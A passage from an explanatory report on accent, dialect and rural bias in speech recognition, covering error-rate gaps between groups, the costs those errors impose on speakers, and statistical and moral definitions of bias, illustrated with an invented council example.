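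Ginjala and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of the same recognisers on Fair-Speech, the collection of American phone commands. These are the WERs for Black and white speakers:

| Recogniser | Version | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points |
| Whisper | large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 points |
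| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points |
| Granite | 2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 points |
| Granite | 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points |

Every larger version made fewer errors for Black speakers, as the first view predicts, but the gap shrank in two model families and grew in the third. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine systems in the study. On Indian accents, Whisper's WER fell from 17.6% with the small version to 13.2% with the medium one, but rose to 19.0% with large-v3, which inserted many words that nobody had said. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of design and training data.

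In Coats's tests on Southern interviews, the fine-tuned small model had a lower error rate (14.3%) than the original large-v3 (18.5%), which has about six times as many parameters. On CORAAL, the original large model did better, with 23.0% against 25.5%. Fine-tuning helped more than model size on speech like the training recordings, but less on a related variety. The fine-tuned large model had the lowest error rate on both.

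Neither view is right on its own. Scale has lowered error rates for most groups and will probably continue to, which narrows the gap in percentage points. But it has not reliably removed the gap, and the increase in errors when a speaker omitted "is" or "are" was no smaller in the larger models that Mojarad and Tang tested. A decisive experiment would train two copies of one model on the same number of additional hours, one on general speech and the other on speech from a particular rural area, then test both on people from that area whose speech was in neither training set.

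### Recording small communities

Collecting the missing speech takes a lot of work. Beck and colleagues used 85 transcribers and several rounds of checking for about 129 hours of calls. They then had software flag a tenth of the segments for another look, and about 40% of those still had minor mistakes.

*Recognizing Every Voice* (2025) shows how quickly transcription becomes the bottleneck. The project recorded 64.8 hours from 277 rural women who speak Bhojpuri, a language of northern India, but its benchmark consists of 72 minutes from 51 of them. The team transcribed another 39 minutes from 100 other women. It also had 15 hours of transcripts from the women in the benchmark, which it therefore could not use for training. Keeping training and test speakers separate gives a more reliable test than dividing recordings by segment, but a small community may not have enough willing people for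 both sets.

Consent is more complicated in a small community. The rules for *SteerDuplex* forbid identifying details and the speech of bystanders, and require permission from everyone recorded. They suit a prompted dialogue better than an interview about village life, where the speaker will name neighbours and relatives. Removing the names may not help much if everyone nearby recognises the voice or the story. The people in Coats's recordings spoke to fieldworkers for a dialect atlas decades ago, and can hardly have foreseen that their speech would be used to train a speech recogniser.

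Torgbi and colleagues worked with calls from people in debt or at risk of losing their homes, so they kept the recordings on encrypted servers and had to destroy them within three months. This protects the callers, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the transcripts or running a newer recogniser on the same calls.

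## What recognition errors cost the speaker

An error in a transcript harms the speaker only if someone acts on it, and no one acts on many errors. A missing "the" in meeting minutes changes nothing, but a wrong name in a voice command can start a call to the wrong person. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, which announced the 2020 study of Black and white speakers, predicted damage to careers and lives through job interviews and courts. The harms researchers have since measured are mostly smaller, such as frustration, extra effort and lower ratings from viewers.

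### How a small gap becomes a large one

A transcript is often either good enough for a task or not, so the share of speakers whose word error rate (WER) is above some limit can matter more than the average WER. In the trade publication Built In, the speech technologist Joan Palmiter Bajorek gives a WER of 10% as the industry's limit for reliable use. The invented example below applies that limit to ten city speakers and ten rural speakers. Each rural speaker's WER is three percentage points higher than the matching city speaker's.

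| Group | WER of each speaker (%) | Average | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 11 | 7% | 1 in 10 |
| Rural | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 14 | 10% | 5 in 10 |

With a gap of three points, the rural group has five times as many unusable transcripts, because several city speakers were just under the limit. If the task allowed a WER of 15%, every transcript in both groups would be usable and the gap would not matter. In the 2020 tests, the average WER was about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, but the share of transcripts with a WER above 50% was 14 times as high.

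### Names, numbers and "not"

A transcript can meet the limit and still get the most important words wrong. In the recordings from Leicester and Bradford, Harrington and colleagues found "I did look at that" transcribed as "I didn't look at that", which turns an admission into a denial. They also found 17 cases in which the recogniser swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, such as "both of you" for "both of us". These make up only about 2% of the substitutions, so correcting them all would hardly change the WER. In the pilot study that Harrington and colleagues cite, most people left wrong pronouns uncorrected, as they did wrong place names.

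Names and numbers are hard to recognise because context gives little help. Almost any digit can follow another in a phone number, and the word "call" does not indicate which friend the speaker means. The recogniser has to rely on the sound alone, so a local accent adds to the risk of error. When Cohn and colleagues tested Whisper on older people's commands to Alexa, they left out the one command with a phone number because it had many errors for everyone. Some of those may have been scoring errors, since a phone number can be written in several ways.

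### Voice assistants and phone menus

People usually notice at once when a voice assistant gets a command wrong, and the main burden is the effort of trying again. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 30 African Americans kept a two-week diary of their use of voice technology. Of these, 28 said they had changed the way they spoke to get better results, and 23 said errors frustrated them. Six said errors made them think of where they were from, and six said errors made them think of their race. One man's phone called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation.

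The figure of 28 out of 30 is weak evidence about African Americans in general, because Mengesha and colleagues chose only people who already believed that errors were caused by how they spoke. They also acknowledge that wrong calls may be just as common among other users.

For a larger study, *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink's team surveyed people in four places between 2023 and 2025 and analysed the answers of 215 of them. The 86 participants in Atlanta were mostly Black, and the 25 in Tucson, Arizona, were mostly Native American. The 61 on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana included Black participants and speakers of French Creole, and the 43 in Miami Beach were mainly of Caribbean, Hispanic or African American background. The table shows what participants said they did when a system failed to understand them. The Atlanta survey offered only one option for changing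 one's speech, which 58% chose.

| Response | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| Slow down | – | 69% | 72% | 76% |
| Speak louder | – | 59% | 84% | 88% |
| Enunciate more | – | 48% | 84% | 84% |
| Change the wording | – | 54% | 60% | 72% |
| Stop using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% |

Some participants also changed their accent. One person on the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. Another spoke slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, and said it worked but felt awkward. Many blamed themselves even though they knew the system was at fault, and one in Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". Even so, three-quarters were willing to give recordings of their voices to improve the systems.

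These results show what speakers of several dialects do and feel, but not how much of it is due to dialect, because the study has no comparison group. Speakers of the standard variety also repeat themselves when an assistant fails. Liang and Wassink also did not measure anyone's error rate or separate rural from urban participants. They interpret the last row of the table as people giving up voice technology altogether, but many may have stopped only for the moment, since all the participants had said they used it regularly and the question was about what they did when it failed.

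Some evidence comes from speech itself, as well as from what people say about it. AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024) reports that AAE speakers adjust their rate and pitch depending on whom they are addressing, including voice technology. Many voice systems wait only a fixed time for an answer, so they may interrupt a speaker who slows down.

An error can do more harm when the user is busy with something else. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* quotes a user who found it dangerous and confusing when the assistant kept failing while they were trying to find their way. The researchers suggest that an assistant should explain an error without blaming the user. Cohn and colleagues cite research in which people who met errors early on used a system less, even after it had improved. If speakers of a dialect stop using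 a system, the company also collects fewer recordings of that dialect to train on.

Recognition errors are harder to correct in phone menus than in assistants with a screen, because callers cannot see what the system has recognised. Callers can press a key or speak to a person instead only if the company offers those options. In Built In, Miriam Vogel of EqualAI feared that Black speakers could be shut out of automated ordering and delivery services, but gave no case in which this had happened.

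### Medical notes and official records

A doctor who dictates a note can read it back and correct a wrong drug name. When software transcribes a conversation with a patient, the patient may never see the transcript, and the doctor may check only a summary. Errors in drug names, doses and short answers such as "no" matter most here.

*Decoding disparities* tested four recognisers on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients at home. Amazon's general system did best overall, with a median WER of 39%. Its WER was 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. The main reason was that the software assigned words to the wrong speaker, even when it had recognised them correctly, so a patient's "no" could appear in the record as the nurse's. Amazon's medical system got 46% of medical names wrong, compared with 61% for the general system. Because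 the study measured only transcripts, it shows how errors could harm patients but not whether they did.

Probation officers in England and Wales face a similar problem with Justice Transcribe, which transcribes and summarises their meetings. According to Harrington and colleagues, the Ministry of Justice regularly publishes the number of meetings and an estimate of the time saved, but no figures on accuracy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the system makes more errors with people from Bradford than with people from London. A colleague who reads the summary months later cannot check it against their own memory of what the person said, as an officer who was at the meeting might.

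### Job interviews

In a one-way video interview, applicants record their answers without an interviewer. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes software that transcribes the answers and compares the words with those successful employees used in interviews. If the software mistranscribes an applicant's words, the applicant could lose points without seeing the transcript.

The best test of whether recognition errors bias automated interview scores found little effect. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. The researchers trained scoring models on one human and four automatic transcripts of each interview. In nearly all the comparisons by second-language status, race and gender, the commercial recognisers were less accurate for some groups, but this did not meaningfully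 bias the scores. This is possibly because a score based on hundreds of words changes little when some of them are wrong. The study did not compare regional accents, and a system that looks for particular keywords could be more sensitive to errors.

Errors may harm the speaker more when a person watches the interview with automatic subtitles. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 Americans one-minute clips of talks by South Asian men, with either accurate or faulty subtitles. AI-generated voices gave each speaker an American or an Indian accent. On a scale from 1 to 5, the speakers' average rating was about 3.9 with accurate subtitles and about 3.5 with faulty ones. Viewers could hear every word, but they rated the speakers as less clear and less knowledgeable when the subtitles were faulty.

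The accent made no difference to the size of this penalty. Speakers of a poorly recognised dialect would still lose more overall, because their subtitles would contain more errors. Kadoma and colleagues took the faulty subtitles from the worst service they tried, which had an average WER of 31%, so the experiment does not show what happens at 5% or 10%. The participants were also not making hiring decisions. An earlier study by other researchers found no effect on ratings.

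*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with 70,000 applicants in which interviews by an AI voice agent led to 12% more job offers than interviews by human recruiters. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Because the 12% is an average, applicants whom the agent often misheard could still have received fewer offers than they would have after an interview with a human.

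### Reading tests for schoolchildren

A program that tests reading aloud compares the words it recognises with the printed text. If a child reads "test" as "tes'", as people say it locally, and the recogniser writes "Tess", the child loses a mark for accent rather than reading. Suppose a child reads 100 words in a minute and misreads four. The correct score is 96 words a minute, but if the recogniser gets ten of the correctly read words wrong, the score falls to 86. A recogniser that favours the expected text may also hide a real mistake by writing "goes" when the child read "go".

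When speech recognition software scores a reading test, young children can hardly challenge their scores, and a teacher would have to listen to the recording to find an error. Such errors are plausible, since recognisers do worse with children than with adults. However, a reading test should be easier than most recognition tasks because the program knows the text in advance.

In 1979, a federal court ordered the school district in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to take AAE into account in its teaching. Mengesha and colleagues recount that a school there had wrongly placed eleven Black children in special education after teachers and standardised tests failed to capture their command of English. People made these mistakes, so the case is not evidence against automated tests, but it shows the harm such tests could do if they also misjudged children's speech.

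### Would a person have done better?

A recognition error leaves the speaker no worse off if a human listener would have misheard the same words. People make mistakes even with standard speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) cites crowdsourced human transcripts of read English with word error rates of 5 to 8%, slightly higher than the recogniser's in the same comparison.

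Court reporters can do much worse with an unfamiliar dialect. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested 27 court reporters in Philadelphia on sentences of everyday African American English. The reporters were a third of the city's official pool, according to an article of the same title that Jones and Kalbfeld wrote for general readers. They heard each sentence twice, with better sound than in court. Their certificates required 95% accuracy, but they got only 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences right. In 31% of cases, the errors changed who did what, when or where. One reporter turned "he don't be in that neighborhood" into "We going to be in this neighborhood". Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

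The researchers chose the sentences for their AAE grammar and played them without context, so the error rate in ordinary testimony may be lower. They also do not describe a comparison with standard English, which would show how much of the difficulty came from dialect. The share of words the reporters got wrong (17%) can't be fairly compared with Whisper's 23% on the CORAAL interviews, because the recordings are so different. A fair comparison would have the reporters and Whisper transcribe the same testimony.

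The harm from recognition errors would also depend on who would otherwise do the job. A nurse who grew up in the patient's village may understand almost everything, whereas the city transcribers in the Indian student study "corrected" what rural students had said. A person can also ask the speaker to repeat something, although Jones and Kalbfeld say that courts discourage this in practice, or at least mark a passage as unclear. CrisperWhisper produced text for most of the stretches that Harrington and colleagues could not make out, and left out the rest without marking the gaps.

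## When a gap in error rates is bias

Suppose a council tests a recogniser before using it to transcribe telephone calls, and finds a word error rate (WER) of 19% for rural callers and 13% for urban ones. One official calls this bias. Another disagrees, saying the recogniser does equally well for rural and urban callers when their speech is of the same kind. Both can be right, because they mean different things by "bias".

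The invented figures are based on a recogniser with a WER of 10% on standard speech and 25% on dialect speech, wherever the speaker lives. Dialect speakers make up 60% of the rural callers and 20% of the urban callers, and everyone says the same number of words.

rural WER = 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 10% = 19%

urban WER = 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 10% = 13%

Within each kind of speech, error rates are the same in town and country. The overall gap of six points comes entirely from the larger share of dialect speakers in the countryside.

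### Four meanings of "bias"

| Meaning | What would establish it | The council's case |
|---|---|---|
| A measured gap between groups | different error rates | yes, 6 points |
| A flaw in the measurement | a test result that differs from the true error rates | none so far |
| Unequal treatment by design | a decision to handle or serve one group differently | error rates alone cannot show it |
| An unjust effect | facts about costs and causes, plus a moral argument | open |

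Engineers usually use "bias" to mean the measured gap itself, and Patel and colleagues describe bias in speech recognition as generally a difference in error rates between groups of speakers. Statisticians use the word for a flaw in measurement, such as the one in India, where urban transcribers tidied rural students' grammar and so produced a rural gap. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* gives a condition, measurement invariance, that rules out this kind of flaw. For transcripts, it requires that the same speech be equally likely to receive a given reference transcript whichever group the speaker belongs to.

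Unequal treatment by design is harder to identify. Even if a developer gives the recogniser no information about where people live, an accent can reveal it. Different treatment is also not always harmful. In the Alexa experiment by Dheram and colleagues, a label for each speaker's group lowered the error rate of the badly served group. Some design choices favour a group unintentionally. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* gives the example of telephone codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission, which degrade women's voices more than men's.

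Confusion over what "bias" means is common in neighbouring fields. For *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in software that processes written language. They found that researchers working on the same task often meant different things by "bias". In 32% of the papers, the work had no apparent moral concern behind it, and in 16% the motivation was vague or missing. They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Their review left out papers on speech, but the advice applies there too, since a difference in error rates does not in itself identify a harm.

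### Equal error rates

The simplest formal standard requires the same average error rate for every group:

E[WER | G = g] = E[WER | G = g′]

Here E is the average, G is the speaker's group, and g and g′ are any two groups. In practice a tester allows a small difference, such as one percentage point. The council's recogniser fails by six points.

A system can meet this standard by performing equally badly for everyone. Patel and colleagues tested a small version of Whisper before and after fine-tuning it on Dutch speech from adult native speakers. They compared how well it recognised speech from similar adults and from five other groups, including children, older people and second-language speakers.

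| Whisper small | Native adults | Average of the other five groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.1% | 55.7% | 1.6 points |
| Fine-tuned | 22.7% | 48.6% | 25.9 points |

Fine-tuning lowered average error rates for both groups but made the gap between them much wider. The native adults were talking on the telephone and the others to a computer, so the setting may explain part of the gap. Even so, hardly anyone would choose the original system because its error rates were more equal.

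The gap and the ratio can also give conflicting results, as they did when noise damaged the voice commands. If the council's supplier cuts the WER to 4% on standard speech and 15% on dialect, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.4, but the ratio grows from 1.46 to 1.71. Patel and colleagues found a similar conflict in their results for speech addressed to a computer, where one system had a slightly smaller average gap from the best-served group than another (18.7 points against 18.9) but a much larger relative gap (71% against 46%).

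### Conditional parity

The official who denies bias has a different standard in mind. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, define it for an outcome X, a group A and some further characteristic Z:

P(X | A = a, Z = z) = P(X | A = a′, Z = z)

The equation must hold for any two groups a and a′, so people who share the characteristic z should face the same distribution of outcomes whichever group they belong to. For the council, X is the WER, A is where the caller lives and Z is the kind of speech. If callers with the same kind of speech have the same distribution of error rates in both places, the recogniser meets this standard exactly, even if it fails the test of equal error rates.

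Ritov and colleagues illustrate the idea with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, which led to allegations of bias. But women tended to apply to departments that admitted few applicants. Adjusting for department revealed a small bias in favour of women.

The Berkeley case is an imperfect parallel for speech recognition. Comparing applicants within departments was a sensible test of whether admissions staff treated men and women alike. Nobody suspects that the council's recogniser uses callers' addresses, so comparing rural and urban speakers of the same dialect tests for an unlikely form of bias. The comparison also does not address the 15-point gap between dialect and standard speakers.

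Conditional parity can also become meaningless. Ritov and colleagues warn about conditioning on a proxy, a characteristic that largely stands in for the group, as an American ZIP code can for race. If every rural caller spoke the dialect and no urban caller did, the WERs would be 25% for rural callers and 10% for urban callers, but the test could never find a violation because there would be no urban dialect speakers to compare with the rural ones. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) adds that an organisation can game the test by choosing the conditions that suit it. A supplier might compare only callers with clear lines, standard grammar and no local place names, and report that the gap had gone.

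### Tape and dialect

Now suppose that the council's rural calls come from an old archive on worn tape, which adds five points to every rural speaker's WER.

| Recordings | Standard speech | Dialect speech | Average | Gap from urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, digital | 10% | 25% | 13% | – |
| Rural, digital | 10% | 25% | 19% | 6 points |
| Rural, tape | 15% | 30% | 24% | 11 points |

The gap has nearly doubled, although nobody's speech has changed. Error rates now differ by five points between rural and urban speakers of the same variety, so the recogniser appears to fail conditional parity as well.

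Tape is a confounder here, as Li and colleagues suspected it was for the Princeville cassettes. It raises the WER, only the rural callers in the archive were recorded on it, and living in the country does not cause anyone's calls to be recorded on worn tape today. The council should remove the tape's effect, preferably by recording new calls.

Dialect also raises the WER and is more common among the rural callers. But people speak it partly because they grew up in the countryside, so it is a mediator, a step on the path from place to WER. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), a paper on auditing algorithms for legal purposes, distinguishes confounders from mediators in the same way. It argues that an effect that runs through a confounder should not count towards discrimination, and that whether an effect that runs through a mediator is justifiable depends on the mediator.

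A characteristic can be a mediator for one question and a confounder for another. Dialect is a mediator if the council wants to know how growing up in the country affects a person's transcripts. It is mostly a confounder if the question is how moving there at 40 affects them, because most people's accents settle before adulthood, and childhood influences both how people speak and where they later live.

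Tape and dialect may also reinforce each other. Suppose the tape adds three points to the error rate for standard speech and eight to the rate for dialect speech. The rural average is then 25% and the gap 12 points. Better recordings would reduce the gap by six points. If the countryside had the same share of dialect speakers as the town but was still recorded on tape, the gap would shrink by eight. Together these reductions come to 14 points, more than the whole gap, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between the two causes.

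### What adjusting for dialect does

To adjust for dialect, a statistician can compare speakers of the same variety, or recalculate both averages as if each place had the same share of dialect speakers. If 40% of callers spoke the dialect in both places, both averages would be 16%. This adjustment shows how the gap arises, which is useful when choosing a remedy, but the council's rural callers still have 19 errors in every hundred words.

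The gap on clear recordings is the difference in dialect shares multiplied by the difference in error rates:

(0.6 − 0.2) × (25% − 10%) = 6 points

The gap will shrink only if one of these factors changes. The dialect could die out in the countryside, or the developer could reduce the system's errors on it. If the WER on dialect speech fell to 15%, the rural average would be 13% and the urban average 11%, a gap of two points.

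Adjusting for tape means something different. If the council will use the recogniser only on digital calls, the adjusted error rate of 19% is the better forecast for its rural callers, and 24% is too high.

### Poor rural connections

Unlike the archive's tape, a bad mobile connection will still damage recordings when people use the system, so it may be more than a confounder even though it has nothing to do with dialect. Herron and colleagues recommend testing groups on recordings of similar quality, but they also see value in noisy recordings because people often use recognisers in noisy places.

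Suppose that a dropout, a short loss of sound, adds five points to the word error rate of any call it affects, and that dropouts affect 40% of rural calls and 10% of urban ones. Dropouts then raise the average rural error rate from 19% to 21% and the average urban rate from 13% to 13.5%, so the gap grows from 6 points to 7.5.

The right figure depends on whether the question is how well the recogniser handles rural speech (a 6-point gap) or how accurate callers' transcripts will be (a 7.5-point gap).

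*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* proposes a stress test for such conditions. The tester applies the same realistic damage to every group's recordings and measures how far each group's error rate rises:

Δ(g) = WER(g, damaged) − WER(g, original)

A dropout should raise the error rate by about the same amount for all groups. The council's recogniser passes this test, because a dropout adds five points for every group. Rural callers would still have more errors from dropouts, since they have more dropouts. The test can therefore detect a recogniser that handles damaged recordings of dialect poorly, but not a shortage of phone masts in rural areas.

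It is also less clear than with dialect who should fix the extra 1.5 points. The developer could train the recogniser on damaged audio, the phone company could improve the network, and the council could offer to call people back on a landline. It would be odd to call the recogniser biased because of a missing mast, but a council that knew of the problem and used the transcripts anyway would share responsibility for the result.

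### Birth countries and political alliances

The distinction between confounders and mediators also matters for the reported link between error rates and the political alignment of speakers' birth countries. DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services in 2021. They used recordings of 2,713 people, born in 171 countries, who had all read the same English paragraph for the Speech Accent Archive. Instead of WER they measured word information lost:

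WIL = 1 − H² / ((H + S + D) × (H + S + I))

H is the number of correct words, and the other letters mean the same as in the WER formula. The measure ranges from 0 for a perfect transcript to 1 for a transcript with no correct words.

The study used NATO membership in January 2022 as a rough sign of a country's alignment with the United States. Its statistical model adjusted for the speaker's age and sex, the age at which they began to speak English, how they learned it, and whether and how long they had lived in an English-speaking country. It also adjusted for whether their first language was English or another Germanic language, such as Dutch or German. All three services still transcribed people born in NATO countries other than the United States significantly better.

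The model uses the square root of WIL, so the size of the effect is hard to read directly. For a speaker from outside NATO with a WIL of 25%, the estimates imply that an otherwise similar speaker from a NATO country would have a WIL of about 19% with Amazon and 21% with Google or Microsoft. DiChristofano and colleagues also tried all 16 of Google's regional settings for English and kept the best transcript for each person, but the link with NATO hardly changed.

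DiChristofano and colleagues see a parallel with the colonial use of English to rank people, and conclude that the problem will not resolve itself as companies collect more data. There is good evidence that error rates are linked to whether a speaker's country belongs to NATO, but weak evidence that politics explains the link. Their adjustment groups French and Polish with Mandarin because none of them is Germanic. Most NATO members are European, and many European languages are related to English, so membership may partly reflect how similar the speaker's first language is to English, which would make similarity a confounder.

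Later work makes this more likely. In *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) scored how far each speaker's first language is from English and tested four open models on six speech collections. Errors generally rose with distance in five of the six, most clearly in the Speech Accent Archive. The study did not include political alliances, and nobody has tested whether the NATO effect survives a finer adjustment for language.

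Wealth and schooling may also be confounders, but the archive has no data on speakers' social background. NATO membership is also a crude measure, since Australia and Japan are close American allies outside it. Politics could still affect error rates if companies had collected more speech from allied countries. Training data would then be a mediator through which alliances affect error rates, so adjusting for it could remove the gap without ruling out political influence.

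### Which differences are legitimate?

Some researchers would use words such as "bias" and "discrimination" only for any gap that remains after accounting for legitimate differences between the groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* describes the reasoning behind conditional parity as tolerating a disparity as long as legitimate characteristics explain it. This view is useful because it keeps people from blaming a recogniser for errors caused by worn tape and makes the accusation of bias specific enough to test.

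The council's rural callers then face no bias if dialect counts as a "legitimate" difference, but if it doesn't, the whole six-point gap in error rates is bias.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) make the moral choice explicit by calling a mediator "resolving" if people accept its influence as non-discriminatory, as many do with the choice of department at Berkeley. They also prove that, even when people agree on which variables are resolving, statistics on groups, characteristics and outcomes cannot in general show whether discrimination remains, because different causal arrangements can produce identical data. For a recogniser, someone may have to examine both the error rates and how the developer chose the training recordings.

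Health researchers also have to choose which differences between groups to adjust for. Jackson, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions*, compare blood pressure control among Black and white Americans. They treat age as "allowable" to adjust for, because younger adults control their blood pressure more easily and the Black participants in such studies are often younger. They do not adjust for income and social position, because these help to produce the disparity, and adjusting for them would make it look smaller than it is.

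By that reasoning, the council should adjust for tape but not for dialect. Dialect is an especially poor excuse for errors by a speech recogniser, whose whole job is to turn people's speech into text. A gap that arises through dialect may still be nobody's fault, but showing that requires an argument about costs and remedies, and calling dialect a legitimate reason for the gap would assume the conclusion. The safest practice is to publish both figures, six points overall and zero within each variety, and to say which differences the second one leaves out.

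### The argument that the gap is unjust

The case for calling the six points unjust rests on four premises:

1. The dialect is as valid a way of speaking as the standard.
2. Recognition errors impose costs on the people who speak it.
3. Developers could reduce those errors.
4. The costs fall on people who are already disadvantaged.

The argument that a gap in error rates is bias also depends on the moral principle that it is wrong to leave disadvantaged people with avoidable burdens because they speak in a valid way. Critics can accept this principle and still reject one of the argument's other premises.

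Almost all linguists would accept that dialects have rules of their own, but a critic can agree and still deny that this makes a gap in error rates bias. The critic would argue that a shared standard lets strangers understand one another and that schools teach it to nearly everyone, so developers may build for that standard and expect users to switch to it, as many already do in job interviews.

The objection that speakers could switch to standard English has some merit for grammar. A teacher may well correct "we was", but few schools teach pupils new vowels, and pronunciation probably causes more of the gap than grammar does. Switching also takes effort, and some people cannot do it at all. Local speech is not inherently harder to recognise, either. The Southern Vowel Shift in the United States keeps most words distinct, and the speech of southern England has its own mergers, such as "caught"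 and "court". Much of the difficulty comes from the recogniser's training data, which the speaker did not choose.

The harms that researchers have measured are mostly modest, and many errors have no consequence. In *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Choi and Choi (2025) argue that small delays still add up to "temporal taxation", an unequal loss of time. They assume that each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to notice and correct, and estimate that a five-minute customer service call could take a speaker of African American English (AAE) two to three minutes longer. Someone who uses voice systems 20 times a day might lose more than 180 hours a year.

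None of these figures was measured, and the yearly total is reached only with 45 minutes a day, the top of their range, on at least 240 days. A more cautious calculation still gives a noticeable loss of time. In a call of 300 words, the council's recogniser makes 75 errors with a dialect speaker and 30 with a standard speaker. If one in ten of the extra 45 errors needs correcting, at 12 seconds each, the dialect speaker loses about 54 seconds. Choi and Choi reasonably suggest that testers measure how long people take to finish a task, because two callers may both succeed while one takes six times as long. The premise can be relied on where people must correct errors or where a wrong name or "not" matters, but it is doubtful for meeting minutes that nobody reads.

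Any company has a limited budget, and there are thousands of local varieties. Spending money on noise or children's voices might help far more people than spending it on one valley's dialect, and fine-tuning on one kind of speech can make recognition of another kind worse. DiChristofano and colleagues say there is "no technical barrier" to a system that works well on any particular accent. That may be true, but a company still has to decide which improvements to fund first.

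The cost of reducing the gap varies by dialect. Fine-tuning has already cut errors substantially on Southern and Scottish speech, and a large company can hardly say it can't afford this work for varieties with millions of speakers. For the speech of a village of 200 people, cost may be a valid objection. Even there, the developer can test the system and publish the results, and the council can let callers speak to a person. These steps cost much less than a new model and remove some of the harm.

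Not all rural people and dialect speakers are disadvantaged. A landowner may have a strong local accent, and the rural Californians in the 2020 study had the lowest error rate. In the Fair-Speech voice commands, the gap in error rates between income groups was no longer consistent after Herron and colleagues matched speakers on other traits. A critic can fairly say that the moral force of the argument from existing disadvantage depends on groups who may not be the ones affected.

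Choi and Choi apply the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, that a new harm is worse when it builds on an old one, to speakers of AAE. The claim that errors compound an injustice is well supported for these speakers, who have high error rates in study after study and a long history of discrimination. For white rural speakers in general, the evidence is too thin to support it, and a council would have to check who its badly served callers are. If they turn out to be well off, the errors may still be unfair, as any avoidable defect in a public service can be, but they don't compound an injustice.

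The case for calling a gap in error rates bias is strongest when the variety is stigmatised and has many speakers, the system is used for something consequential, and the developer has the means to reduce the gap. It is weakest when the community is small and prosperous and nobody relies on the transcripts of its calls. Two councils could therefore measure the same six-point gap and reach different conclusions about whether it is bias.

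### Disrespect

Choi and Choi think the deeper wrong is disrespect. They distinguish neutral sorting, which every recogniser does when it matches sounds to words, from harmful discrimination. In their view, sorting becomes harmful when errors fall systematically on speech that society already looks down on, because this signals that some voices matter less. For example, they count a systematic and persistent gap between 95% accuracy for standard dialects and 70% for AAE as disrespect, even if nobody intended it.

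Choi and Choi can reply that the disrespect lies in what people do with a program if someone objects that the program itself has no attitudes and so cannot respect or disrespect anybody. They point to developers who collect mainly standard speech, companies that do not disclose their gaps, and systems that leave all the adapting to the speaker. An outsider can check each of these and so tell a company that is working on a gap from one that has known about it for years and done nothing.

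The account is less helpful for deciding how large a gap must be, because Choi and Choi set no threshold between 95% and 70%. On their view, size alone cannot be enough, since recognisers also do badly with young children and few people would call that an insult to children. The AAE case is different because people have long held the dialect in contempt, so the charge of disrespect needs much the same evidence about disadvantage as the argument from practical harm. The charge also gives a reason to object when the practical harm is small. Someone whose phone keeps getting their speech wrong may lose only a few seconds and still reasonably feel that the product was made for other people.

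### Accent, rural residence and income in law

A gap can be unjust but legal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The list does not include accent, rural residence or income, though accent can matter as a sign of national origin or race. Britain's Equality Act 2010, as passed, protects race, including ethnic and national origins, but not region, class or income as such. A rural gap might still support a claim if the badly served callers were mostly of one race, as they would be in Princeville.

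Choi and Choi add that in the United States, legal claims that a neutral practice has unequal effects typically require statistical evidence of a disparity. The council's choice between 6 points and zero could therefore matter in court. Choi and Choi also mention New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, and the Americans with Disabilities Act, which can cover speech affected by a disability but not a regional accent. They wrote in 2025, and the law may have changed since.
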